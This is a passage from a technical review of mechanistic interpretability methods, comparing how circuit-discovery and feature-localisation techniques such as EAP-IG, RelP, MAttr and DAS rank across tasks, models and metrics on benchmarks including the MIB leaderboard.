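| Coloured objects | SCA | EAP and EAP-IG |
| Greater-than, years | Level | Unusable |
| Greater-than, prices | EAP-IG | Unusable |
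| Capital–country | SCA | Level |
| Person–country | Level | Level |
| Person–profession | EAP-IG | EAP-IG |
| Gender bias | SCA | EAP-IG |
| Gendered pronoun | EAP-IG | EAP-IG |
| SVA | Level | Level |
| SVA, "is" or "are" only | Level | Level |
| SVA, BLiMP sentences | SCA | EAP and EAP-IG |

In GPT-2 small, SCA leads on four tasks, EAP-IG leads on three, and they tie on five. SCA's four leads are all within the top ten heads. In Pythia-160M, SCA leads on no tasks, and its four leads from GPT-2 small become three losses and a tie. The abstract's claim that SCA "performs comparably or exceeds" the EAP methods in both models overstates these results.

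The two greater-than tasks are unusable in Pythia-160M because patching all the heads barely changes the score. Dividing by such a small change sends r(K) above 1.5 and below −0.5, even for random rankings.

Some of the ties are also uninformative. On SVA and its "is" or "are" version in GPT-2 small, SCA, all three EAP methods and even one of the simple baselines level off at an r of about 0.25 to 0.35. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the MLPs, which the test doesn't patch. That can't be the explanation, because by their definition r reaches 0 once the test has patched every head, whatever the MLPs do.

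They suggest that EAP-IG does better when a few specific edges account for most of the model's behavior on a task. This explanation doesn't fit their own analysis of the tasks well. They describe factual recall as the most isolated computation in GPT-2 small, yet SCA leads on capital–country and ties on person–country. They also find no dedicated circuit for the pronoun tasks, yet EAP-IG leads on gendered pronoun.

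On IOI, how SCA compares with the EAP methods depends on the score. The r(K) curves are close, and the top ten heads from SCA and from EAP-IG are all among the 26 that humans found. But over the whole ranking, SCA has an average precision of 0.694 against those 26 heads, while the EAP methods get 0.86 to 0.89. SCA's perfect top ten is also slightly lucky, since it averaged 9.3 out of ten in a separate check with three seeds. Zhang and colleagues don't specify what those seeds control. In the twelve-task comparison itself, they repeated only the random baseline, with five random orderings, and they didn't test whether the order of the methods was reliable.

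### Consistency and specificity in larger models

A faithful circuit can still reveal little about its task, for example if the same components would turn up for any task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this with EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), a method from 2025. RelP multiplies the same difference in activations by a relevance signal instead of an ordinary gradient. It computes this signal in one backward pass through the network, using fixed rules.

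They used five models of roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, MCQA, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge, each with 1,000 prompts for finding circuits and 200 held-out prompts for testing them. For each prompt they took the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consists of the components that appear for at least half of the prompts. They then measured three things:

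- Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost from zeroing the circuit, compared with zeroing a random set of the same size and make-up, as a share of normal accuracy.
- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without another task's circuit.

Li and Subramani did this once with attention heads and whole MLPs as the units, and once with single MLP neurons.

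| Measure | EAP-IG, heads and MLPs | RelP, heads and MLPs | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, median | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Necessity, mean | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, mean, in points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

With heads and MLPs, EAP-IG does better than RelP on consistency and necessity, and RelP does better on specificity. With neurons, the ranking reverses on all three metrics, though by small margins.

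RelP's lead on specificity also comes entirely from the Gemma models. Here are the gaps for heads and MLPs, in points, under two ablation types:

| Model | EAP-IG, zero | RelP, zero | EAP-IG, mean | RelP, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 1.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 1.7 | −0.3 |
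| Qwen3 4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 0.4 | 3.5 |

In the other three models, the leading method changes when mean ablation replaces zero ablation. Those differences are under 4 points, and an accuracy of 70% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so they are best treated as ties.

EAP-IG's lead on necessity is larger and holds in all five models, but the Gemma figures need careful interpretation. EAP-IG's circuit for addition contains 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 MLPs, which leaves too few outside the circuit to form a random set of the same make-up. It's no surprise that a model fails without nearly all its MLPs, or that such a circuit isn't specific to addition.

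Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the task does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task share 23% of their combined components on average, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56%.

Some results differ greatly from the averages over tasks. Removing the components found only in addition's circuit reduces accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. For the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components reduces accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more. Removing the neuron circuit for IOI doesn't reduce IOI accuracy. Li and Subramani give 95% confidence intervals for necessity and average the results over tasks and models. They weren't trying to rank the two methods, and they don't test the ranking.

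### Near-copies among the tasks

Some of these tasks are almost the same. Three of the twelve in Zhang and colleagues' suite test subject-verb agreement. The "is" or "are" version uses sentences from the same collection as the main one, but only those without a distracting second noun. The two greater-than tasks differ mainly in whether the numbers are years or prices.

Hanna and colleagues had already tested this overlap, using the price task and two other variants they kept out of their ranking. The two greater-than circuits, for years and for prices, shared at least 60% of their combined nodes and about 40% of their edges. Most unrelated pairs of tasks shared between 5% and 15% of their edges. Each greater-than circuit also worked well on the other's task.

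Zhang and colleagues grouped their tasks by how similar SCA's main directions were. In GPT-2 small, the twelve tasks fall into six groups: number comparison, agreement, factual recall, gender and profession, IOI, and coloured objects. In Pythia-160M, person–profession forms a seventh group. SCA is one of the methods under comparison, so this grouping isn't an independent check, but it agrees with Hanna and colleagues about greater-than. In Li and Subramani's suite, ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are near-copies, sharing 76% to 96% of their combined components.

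| Comparison | Tasks | Distinct groups | Models | Prompts per task | Seeds | Treatment of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 1, plus 2 larger ones | 190 to 2,000 (100 in the larger models) | One draw of prompts | By task, no test |
| Zhang and colleagues | 12 | 6 or 7 | 2 | 100, each with 5 paraphrases | One draw of prompts | By task, no test |
| Li and Subramani | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1,000, plus 200 held out | One draw of prompts | Averages, no test of the order |

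The result is already weak, and counting groups of tasks instead of individual tasks makes it weaker. In GPT-2 small, SCA does better overall in three groups and EAP-IG in two, and they tie on IOI. Three to two is too small a margin to show which method is better. A later section shows how many tasks that would take.

Near-copies can also fail together. In Pythia-160M, one problem with the score removed both greater-than tasks, a sixth of the suite. At other times their results differ, as in GPT-2 small, where SCA ties with EAP-IG on years but falls behind on prices. The model uses much the same circuit for both, so the difference probably comes from the prompts. Paraphrases of the price prompts produce noisier gradients. The average distance between paraphrases of one prompt is 0.53 times the distance between different prompts, compared with 0.34 for years. But noise alone doesn't predict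 where SCA loses, since SCA leads on coloured objects, where this ratio is highest, at 0.81.

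## The MIB circuit leaderboard: IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice and science questions

The comparisons discussed so far each used their own prompts, models and scores, so nobody could add a method from one paper to another paper's table. Mueller and colleagues built MIB in 2025 to give everyone the same test. Its circuit track has four tasks, four models and two scores, and anyone can submit a method. The ranking of methods still changes with the task, the model and the score.

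### Eleven cells

A model enters a task only if it gets at least 75% of the prompts right. That leaves eleven pairs of model and task, or cells:

| Model | IOI | Arithmetic | MCQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | yes | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | yes | – | yes | – | – | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | yes | – | yes | yes | – | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
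| Cells | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Private test prompts | 1,000 | 2,000 | 50 | 1,188 | 586 | |

Arithmetic consists of addition and subtraction, with 1,000 test prompts each. Papers that report them separately count 12 cells.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how a submission works. Each task has training prompts for finding circuits, validation prompts for tuning, a public test set and a private one. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets. Every prompt has one fixed corrupted version, so all entrants work from the same pairs, though MIB also has other kinds of corrupted prompt. For each cell, an entrant uploads either nine circuits, with 0.1% to 50% of the edges, or one list of importance scores from which the leaderboard builds the nine circuits. The full model is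 the tenth point on the faithfulness curve.

These ten points have very unequal weights. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) writes CPR as a trapezoidal sum, in which the circuit with half the edges has 40% of the weight, the full model 25%, and the circuit with a fifth of the edges 20%. The six smallest circuits, with 5% of the edges or fewer, together have about 7%.

A method's CPR and CMD can also come from different circuits. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB's software sorts edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. Edges that work against the right answer therefore enter the CPR circuits last, but can enter the CMD circuits early. Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding circuits that do the task well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including what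 it does badly.

The headline score is an average across models and tasks. A plain average over model-task pairs includes four scores for IOI, three each for MCQA and ARC, and one for arithmetic, so the 50 MCQA prompts count three times as much as the 2,000 arithmetic prompts. The same average includes five scores for Llama and one for GPT-2.

### Reversals between tasks

The table below gives some of the scores that Arad and colleagues report for four of MIB's baseline methods, all using values from corrupted prompts. They report no CMD scores for node attribution patching with integrated gradients (NAP-IG).

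| Score | Cell | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPR (higher is better) | IOI, Qwen | 0.26 | 1.63 | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| CPR | MCQA, Gemma | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.71 |
| CPR | MCQA, Llama | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.87 |
| CPR | ARC Easy, Gemma | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.70 | 1.53 |
| CPR | ARC Easy, Llama | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| CPR | ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
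| CMD (lower is better) | IOI, Qwen | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | – |
| CMD | MCQA, Llama | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 | – |
| CMD | ARC Easy, Gemma | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | – |
| CMD | ARC Easy, Llama | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 | – |
| CMD | ARC Challenge, Llama | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 | – |

NAP-IG has the highest CPR score of any method, including the 2025 shared-task entries, on MCQA for both Gemma and Llama. But on both ARC sets for Llama it scores 0.26, close to the score of random circuits (about 0.25), even though ARC uses the same four-option format as MCQA.

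That result didn't hold when Arora and colleagues reran NAP-IG and scored it on the validation prompts. On Llama they got 1.03 for MCQA, 0.98 for ARC Easy and 0.93 for ARC Challenge, so NAP-IG no longer beats EAP-IG-inputs on MCQA and is far from random on ARC. Its average over the 12 cells barely changed, from 0.85 to 0.82, so comparing only the averages would suggest a successful replication. They don't discuss the difference, which could come from the prompts, the settings or the code.

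The number of integration steps also matters a great deal. With the usual five steps, NAP-IG scored 0.25, which is random level, on both IOI and MCQA for Qwen. With ten steps it scored 1.37 and 1.02, and its lowest score in any cell was 0.95.

Scores so close to 0.25 probably mean that one essential node is missing from every circuit except the full model. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods disagree with the strong ones much more about MLPs than about attention heads. In later experiments on GPT-2 small, corrupting the first MLP alone destroyed performance on every task tested. A method that ranks such an MLP near the bottom will look random however well it orders the other nodes, much as EAP failed on subject-verb agreement because it missed a single edge.

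In the CMD reversal, EAP-IG-activations is far better than EAP on IOI for Qwen and far worse on ARC Challenge for Llama. This reversal may depend on the model as well as the task, even though IOI requires copying a name and ARC requires some knowledge of science. On ARC Easy, the two methods tie for Gemma, and EAP-IG-activations does much worse only for Llama. MIB reports ARC Challenge and arithmetic results only for Llama, so for those tasks its results can't separate an effect of the task from an effect of the model.

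### The column with a known circuit

CPR and CMD don't check whether a circuit is the right one. One column of MIB does, by giving each method's AUROC on a small InterpBench transformer with a known circuit:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 |
| EAP, corrupted prompts | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.44 |

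EAP-IG-inputs ranks last among the real methods here, but it has the best average CPR and CMD in the EAP family. EAP also recovers the known circuit better with mean ablation than with corrupted prompts, although mean ablation gives a worse CMD in all eleven cells.

The column covers only one such model, so it should not outweigh the others. It is also noisy. In the random row, one set of random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5, so the 0.02 gap between EAP and EAP-IG-inputs is too small to interpret. EAP-IG-activations leads EAP-IG-inputs by 0.10, which is harder to attribute to noise. None of the shared-task entries has an InterpBench score.

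### Leaving out one task at a time

A simple way to test an average is to drop one task and see whether the winner changes. EAP's CMD scores in the eleven cells add up to 0.83, those of EAP-IG-inputs to 0.75 and those of EAP-IG-activations to 1.04. Dividing by 11 gives means of 0.075, 0.068 and 0.095, so EAP-IG-inputs wins. On the three ARC cells the sums are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.71. Subtract these and divide by the remaining eight cells, and EAP-IG-activations goes from last to first:

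| Cells in the mean | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 0.075 | 0.068 | 0.095 | EAP-IG-inputs |
| Without IOI (7 left) | 0.083 | 0.093 | 0.137 | EAP |
| Without arithmetic (10 left) | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.104 | EAP-IG-inputs |
| Without MCQA (8 left) | 0.074 | 0.059 | 0.099 | EAP-IG-inputs |
| Without ARC (8 left) | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.041 | EAP-IG-activations |
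| Llama only (5) | 0.080 | 0.096 | 0.162 | EAP |
| Every model except Llama (6) | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.038 | EAP-IG-activations |

Each of the three methods ranks first for some choice of tasks. In the last two rows, the order on Llama is the reverse of the order on the other three models, which undermines the ranking more than the choice of tasks does. Two of the three ARC cells are on Llama, so the ARC result largely reflects the order on that model.

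A single cell can change which method has the better average. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP by 0.13 on IOI for Qwen, but EAP has the better mean over the other ten cells (0.068 against 0.073, where lower is better). The two methods are hard to separate by counting wins across all eleven cells, since EAP-IG-inputs wins four, EAP wins three, and four are ties at two decimal places.

Weighting each task equally seems fairer than weighting each cell equally, but it requires deciding what counts as a task. If ARC is one task, the means are 0.060 for EAP-IG-inputs, 0.066 for EAP and 0.085 for EAP-IG-activations, the same order as before. If ARC Easy and ARC Challenge are separate tasks, EAP and EAP-IG-inputs are nearly equal, at 0.082 and 0.083.

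The top of the CPR ranking is more stable. Among the four methods above, EAP-IG-inputs ranks first with an average of 1.56 and EAP-IG-activations second with 1.30, and both keep their ranks when any one task is dropped. EAP ranks third with 0.93 and NAP-IG fourth with 0.89, but dropping either IOI or ARC reverses their order.

Several papers from 2026 used only part of MIB. Saurez and colleagues used its scores but skipped ARC, the task that changes the CMD winner in the table above. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP only on the Llama cells, over three random seeds, and reports the best CMD on three tasks and the second best on the other two. Given how the EAP family behaves, this result may not carry over to smaller models. Arora and colleagues later ran RelP on whole nodes across all four models and found a CPR of 0.25, the random level, on IOI for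 both GPT-2 and Qwen.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores of EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Their sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores. Their hybrid ensemble averages the scores from this edge pruning with those of the three methods in the parallel ensemble.

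Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, scored whole paths from input to output. Their method, Isolating Path Effects (IPE), removes or corrupts the information passed along one path without changing other paths that use the same edges.

Nikankin and colleagues kept the edge scores of EAP-IG and changed how the circuit gets built from them. The usual greedy algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, adding the top-ranked edges that feed the parts it has already chosen. They tried three changes:

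- Integer linear programming (ILP) finds the set of edges with the highest total score, subject to a size limit and a rule that every node in use has an edge in and an edge out.
- Bootstrapping redraws the training prompts ten times and discards edges whose scores aren't reliably positive or reliably negative. On IOI in GPT-2, 9.1% of edges changed sign between draws.
- A positive–negative ratio reserves a share of the circuit for edges with positive scores.

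The bootstrap filter lets through some edges of uncertain sign because its confidence interval is about three times too narrow. The calculation divides the spread of the ten bootstrap means by the square root of ten, but that spread is already an estimate of the standard error.

Arad and colleagues' tables don't support their summary, which says that every entry matches or beats the strongest baselines. On IOI, IPE has a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2, which ties for the best score, but 0.57 for Qwen, where random circuits get 0.72. On MCQA, the ILP and bootstrapping entry gets 0.07 for Gemma but 0.45 for Llama, where plain EAP gets 0.09. Both entries do well on one model and poorly on another for the same task. Nikankin and colleagues' paper can't explain the 0.45 because it covers only six cells, none of them on Llama. ILP becomes too slow as the number of edges grows.

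Their validation results show the same dependence on the model. On IOI, bootstrapping alone improved Gemma's CMD from 0.056 to 0.035 but worsened Qwen's from 0.025 to 0.285. On MCQA, it again helped Gemma and hurt Qwen. They also chose the positive–negative ratio separately for each cell, so one row of the leaderboard can represent several configurations.

On the public test sets, their chosen combination for CMD beats the greedy baseline in four of six cells. Those wins are at most 0.003, while the loss on IOI for Gemma is 0.010. The combination's average over the six cells is slightly worse than the baseline's, at 0.077 against 0.075, so which method ranks higher depends on whether one counts wins or takes the mean.

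Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.62 for their greedy EAP-IG baseline on IOI with Gemma, while the shared-task table lists 3.20 for EAP-IG-inputs. The baseline rows in the shared-task tables appear to be MIB's public-test scores, although the captions describe all the scores as private. A gap of 0.01 or 0.02 between an entry and a baseline means very little.

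Arad and colleagues conclude that "there is no clear winner" and that the best method depends on the metric. The best method also depends on the model.

### Missing cells

The three ensembles each have scores for IOI on GPT-2 and Qwen and for MCQA on Qwen. IPE also has three scores, but the third appears under arithmetic for Llama in the CMD table and under MCQA for Qwen in the CPR table, so one of the tables probably has it in the wrong column. The ILP and bootstrapping entry has nine scores. Arad and colleagues point out that a missing score doesn't necessarily mean that a method is slow, since the team may have lacked GPUs before the deadline.

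Here are CMD averages over whatever cells a method filled, beside averages over the three cells that the ensembles filled:

| Method | Cells filled | Mean over its own cells | Mean over the three shared cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid ensemble | 3 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Parallel ensemble | 3 | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Sequential ensemble | 3 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 11 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| EAP | 11 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
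| ILP and bootstrapping | 9 | 0.080 | 0.037 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 11 | 0.095 | 0.030 |

The hybrid ensemble and EAP-IG-activations perform equally well on the leaderboard cells they share. The ensemble looks three times as good when each method is averaged over all of its own cells, because the ensembles' means cover an easier set of tasks. They leave out ARC, where poor results make the average for EAP-IG-activations much worse.

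Guessing the hybrid ensemble's eight missing scores can't settle its overall rank, because the rank depends on the guess. If it got random-level scores in those cells, its overall mean would be 0.53, and it would rank below every method in the table that has all eleven scores. To match EAP-IG-inputs overall, it would need to average about 0.083 in the missing cells. EAP-IG-inputs averages 0.078 in those cells and EAP-IG-activations averages 0.119, so the hybrid ensemble could plausibly rank above or below EAP-IG-inputs.

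Comparing each pair of methods on the cells they share sounds like the obvious fix. With these numbers it produces a circle:

1. EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP-IG-activations over eleven cells, 0.068 to 0.095.
2. EAP-IG-activations beats the parallel ensemble over three cells, 0.030 to 0.037.
3. The parallel ensemble beats EAP-IG-inputs over the same three cells, 0.037 to 0.043.

No ranking from best to worst is consistent with all three results. The gaps over three cells are small enough for rounding to matter, but the problem would remain with perfect measurements because different pairs are compared on different tasks. Methods can be ranked overall only if they have scores in the same cells, and on CMD only the baselines do.

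### The leaderboard in 2026

The leaderboard stayed open after the shared task. As of September 2026, the top entry was Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), by Arora and colleagues, with an average CPR of 5.6 on the private test sets, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr led in every combination of model and task, by between 46% and 343%, so the top method by CPR doesn't depend on the task.

MAttr is a learned mask that ranks components for every circuit size at once. Each component has a score s, and each training step goes as follows:

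1. Draw a circuit size k at random, with every size equally likely.
2. Give each component the mask value α = σ(s + c), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and c is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model with clean and corrupted values mixed according to α, as in other learned masks.
4. Adjust the scores to increase the logit difference.

Averaging the logit difference over equally likely circuit sizes is nearly the same as measuring the area under the faithfulness curve. MAttr therefore trains on something very close to CPR, which explains much of its lead. When Arora and colleagues sampled small sizes more often, the average validation CPR of their node-level circuits fell from 2.06 to 1.85.

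The lead has a price. A CPR far above 1 means that the circuits overshoot, preferring the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. On IOI for GPT-2, MAttr's edge circuits reach a validation CPR of 10.59. The full model contributes only 0.25 of that, so f must average nearly 14 over the other sizes. And since CMD is the area between the curve and 1, for any one set of circuits it can't be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1:

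CMD ≥ |CPR − 1|

Circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 have an average CMD of at least 4.6, while random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. Other circuits could do better on CMD, but we can learn little about how the full model reaches its answer from the ones that top the leaderboard.

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in October with a rival method, JuntaLearner. It learns which sets of components do the most damage when corrupted together, starting with large sets and shrinking them. This reveals backup components that single-component tests miss. The paper compares one untuned JuntaLearner run per cell with MAttr's released node-level circuits on the 12 public test cells. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, and JuntaLearner has the better CMD.

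They also used scores that MIB doesn't have. "Kill" is the share of the model's performance that disappears when only the circuit is corrupted, and "net" is kill minus the average damage that the same corruption does to other tasks. JuntaLearner does better on both. It trains on what kill measures, by corrupting the circuit itself, just as MAttr trains on what CPR measures. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also propose a summary that gives small circuits more weight. MAttr does better on this summary when it is applied to faithfulness, because its average curve rises slightly faster on the MIB cells.

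Below first place, the order still moves. Arora and colleagues ran edge pruning in all 12 cells, which the shared task never managed. Its average validation CPR of 2.53 is well above the 1.56 of EAP-IG-inputs, and it wins all nine cells on GPT-2, Qwen and Llama. It loses all three on Gemma:

| Gemma cell | Edge pruning | EAP-IG-inputs | MAttr |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.24 | 3.12 | 4.90 |
| MCQA | 0.87 | 1.61 | 2.67 |
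| ARC Easy | 0.97 | 1.61 | 2.53 |

Edge pruning used the same learning rate and target size in every cell, so better tuning on Gemma might close the gap. Until someone tries that, a researcher working with Gemma would do better with EAP-IG-inputs than with the method with the higher average.

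## Feature methods across tasks and variables

MIB's other leaderboard ranks feature methods, which are used to look for one concept inside a hidden vector. One method has the best average almost everywhere, so the top of this ranking is steadier than any ranking within the EAP family. Lower down, the order changes with the task, and some scores don't measure what their labels suggest.

### Swapping one variable

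Mueller and colleagues begin with a guess about how a model solves a task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. For addition it is the method taught at school, and the variable is the carry, which is 1 when the ones digits add up to ten or more. The test of a method then goes like this:

1. Run the model on a counterfactual prompt such as "30+47=", where the carry is 0. At one layer and word position, convert the hidden vector to new coordinates with the featurizer, and save the coordinates that the method assigns to the carry.
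2. Run the model on the clean prompt "17+25=", where the carry is 1. Overwrite the same coordinates with the saved values and convert the vector back.
3. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Without its carry, 17+25 comes to 32, so the model should now answer 32 instead of 42.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the model and the algorithm agree after the swap. Pairs count only if the model gets both original prompts right.

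MCQA and ARC have two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. In the salmon question, pink is option D. Suppose the counterfactual labels its options E, Z, F and L and puts pink third, so its answer is F. Swapping in the counterfactual's position should make the model answer C, the label of the third option in the clean prompt, while swapping in its letter should make the model answer F.

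The track also has its own task, RAVEL, which asks for a city's country, continent or language. Swapping the continent should change the answers to continent questions and leave all other answers unchanged. MIB combines these two requirements in one score, while *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, scores them separately.

The IIA of an intervention that does nothing depends on the variable. In RAVEL, half the prompts ask about an attribute that shouldn't change, so doing nothing scores about 50. It scores about 33 on the answer's position, 25 on the carry and 0 on the answer's letter. An IIA of 50 is therefore no better than doing nothing on RAVEL, though it is a partial success on the other variables.

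### The methods

- The full vector baseline swaps every coordinate.
- Desiderata-based masking (DBM) learns which coordinates to swap, by training an on-off mask to produce the expected answers. On its own it works with the vector's ordinary coordinates, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) rotates the vector so that the new coordinates follow the directions in which the data vary most. DBM then picks among them.
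- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rebuild each hidden vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions, called features or latents. DBM picks among these too. The dictionaries come from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the directions themselves from the expected answers.

DAS is the only method that uses the variable to build its coordinates, so Mueller and colleagues expected it to score highest and used its score as an upper reference point for the others.

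### Scores by task, variable and model

Each entry is the mean IIA over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The "No change" column gives the approximate score for doing nothing.

| Task and variable | Model | No change | DAS | DBM, neurons | DBM, PCA | DBM, SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy, letter | Gemma | 0 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
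| ARC Easy, letter | Llama | 0 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC Easy, position | Gemma | 33 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| ARC Easy, position | Llama | 33 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| MCQA, letter | Gemma | 0 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| MCQA, letter | Llama | 0 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
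| MCQA, letter | Qwen | 0 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma | 33 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| MCQA, position | Llama | 33 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen | 33 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma | 25 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama | 25 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
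| RAVEL, continent | Gemma | 50 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, continent | Llama | 50 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma | 50 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama | 50 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma | 50 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
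| RAVEL, language | Llama | 50 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

DAS has the highest mean in 17 of the 18 rows. The exception is addition in Gemma, where DAS averages 31 and DBM on neurons averages 33. At the best layer, they score 35 and 43. Mueller and colleagues describe all the Gemma addition results as at chance, so the ranking there is little evidence about DAS. Gemma splits a number into digits while Llama processes it as one unit, and they think this explains the difference between the models' results.

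Neither PCA nor SAE features consistently rank higher. PCA leads by 8 to 17 points on ARC, and SAE features lead by 1 to 3 on RAVEL. Across the 16 rows that have both, PCA averages 57.3 and SAE features average 57.5. Excluding ARC puts SAE features ahead by 4 points on average, while excluding only MCQA puts PCA ahead by about 3.

It's odd that the ranking reverses between ARC and MCQA, because they share a format and the same two variables. Mueller and colleagues suspect that MCQA's roughly 100 training examples are too few to find good principal components. The SAEs were already trained, so this didn't affect them. If that's right, training on more MCQA questions might remove the reversal.

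IOI needs a separate table because its score is an error in the logit difference, so lower is better. The variables are the position and identity of the subject, the person who gives something. Mueller and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small, and only four attention heads that the original IOI work had already identified, so the methods didn't have to find the right heads.

| Method | Error, subject's position | Error, subject's identity |
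|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DBM, neurons | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM, PCA | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS ranks first again, though by only 0.02 on position. The scores are mean squared errors, so 2.2 means a typical error of about 1.5 logits. That is about as large as the effect of flipping the subject's identity, which changes the logit difference by 2 × 0.768 in the fitted formula that supplies the expected values. Some of the error probably comes from the formula, since even a perfect featurizer couldn't make every sentence follow an average linear trend.

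One team entered the feature track of the 2025 shared task with two featurizers that add non-linear steps to DAS during training. Arad and colleagues report significant gains over DAS across tasks and models. The gains are large on RAVEL in Llama, where the simpler featurizer scores 84 for continent, 70 for country and 72 for language. On MCQA, the gains range from 0 to 4 points, and on Llama addition the only entry scores 53, against 54 for DAS. Arad and colleagues also warn that such flexible featurizers may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model.

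### Mean over layers or best layer

At the best layer, DAS alone ranks first in 11 rows, ties for first in two, and ranks lower in five. On ARC letters in Gemma, it falls from first to fourth, and the full vector rises from last to first with a perfect score of 100.

Four of those five losses are on the letter variable, where scores at the best layer are useless for ranking methods. The hidden vector at the last layer and last word position determines the next word, so replacing all of it copies the counterfactual's answer. That answer is the right result for this variable, so the full vector is guaranteed to succeed. DAS swapped only half the dimensions for this variable, which may be why it sometimes falls a little short.

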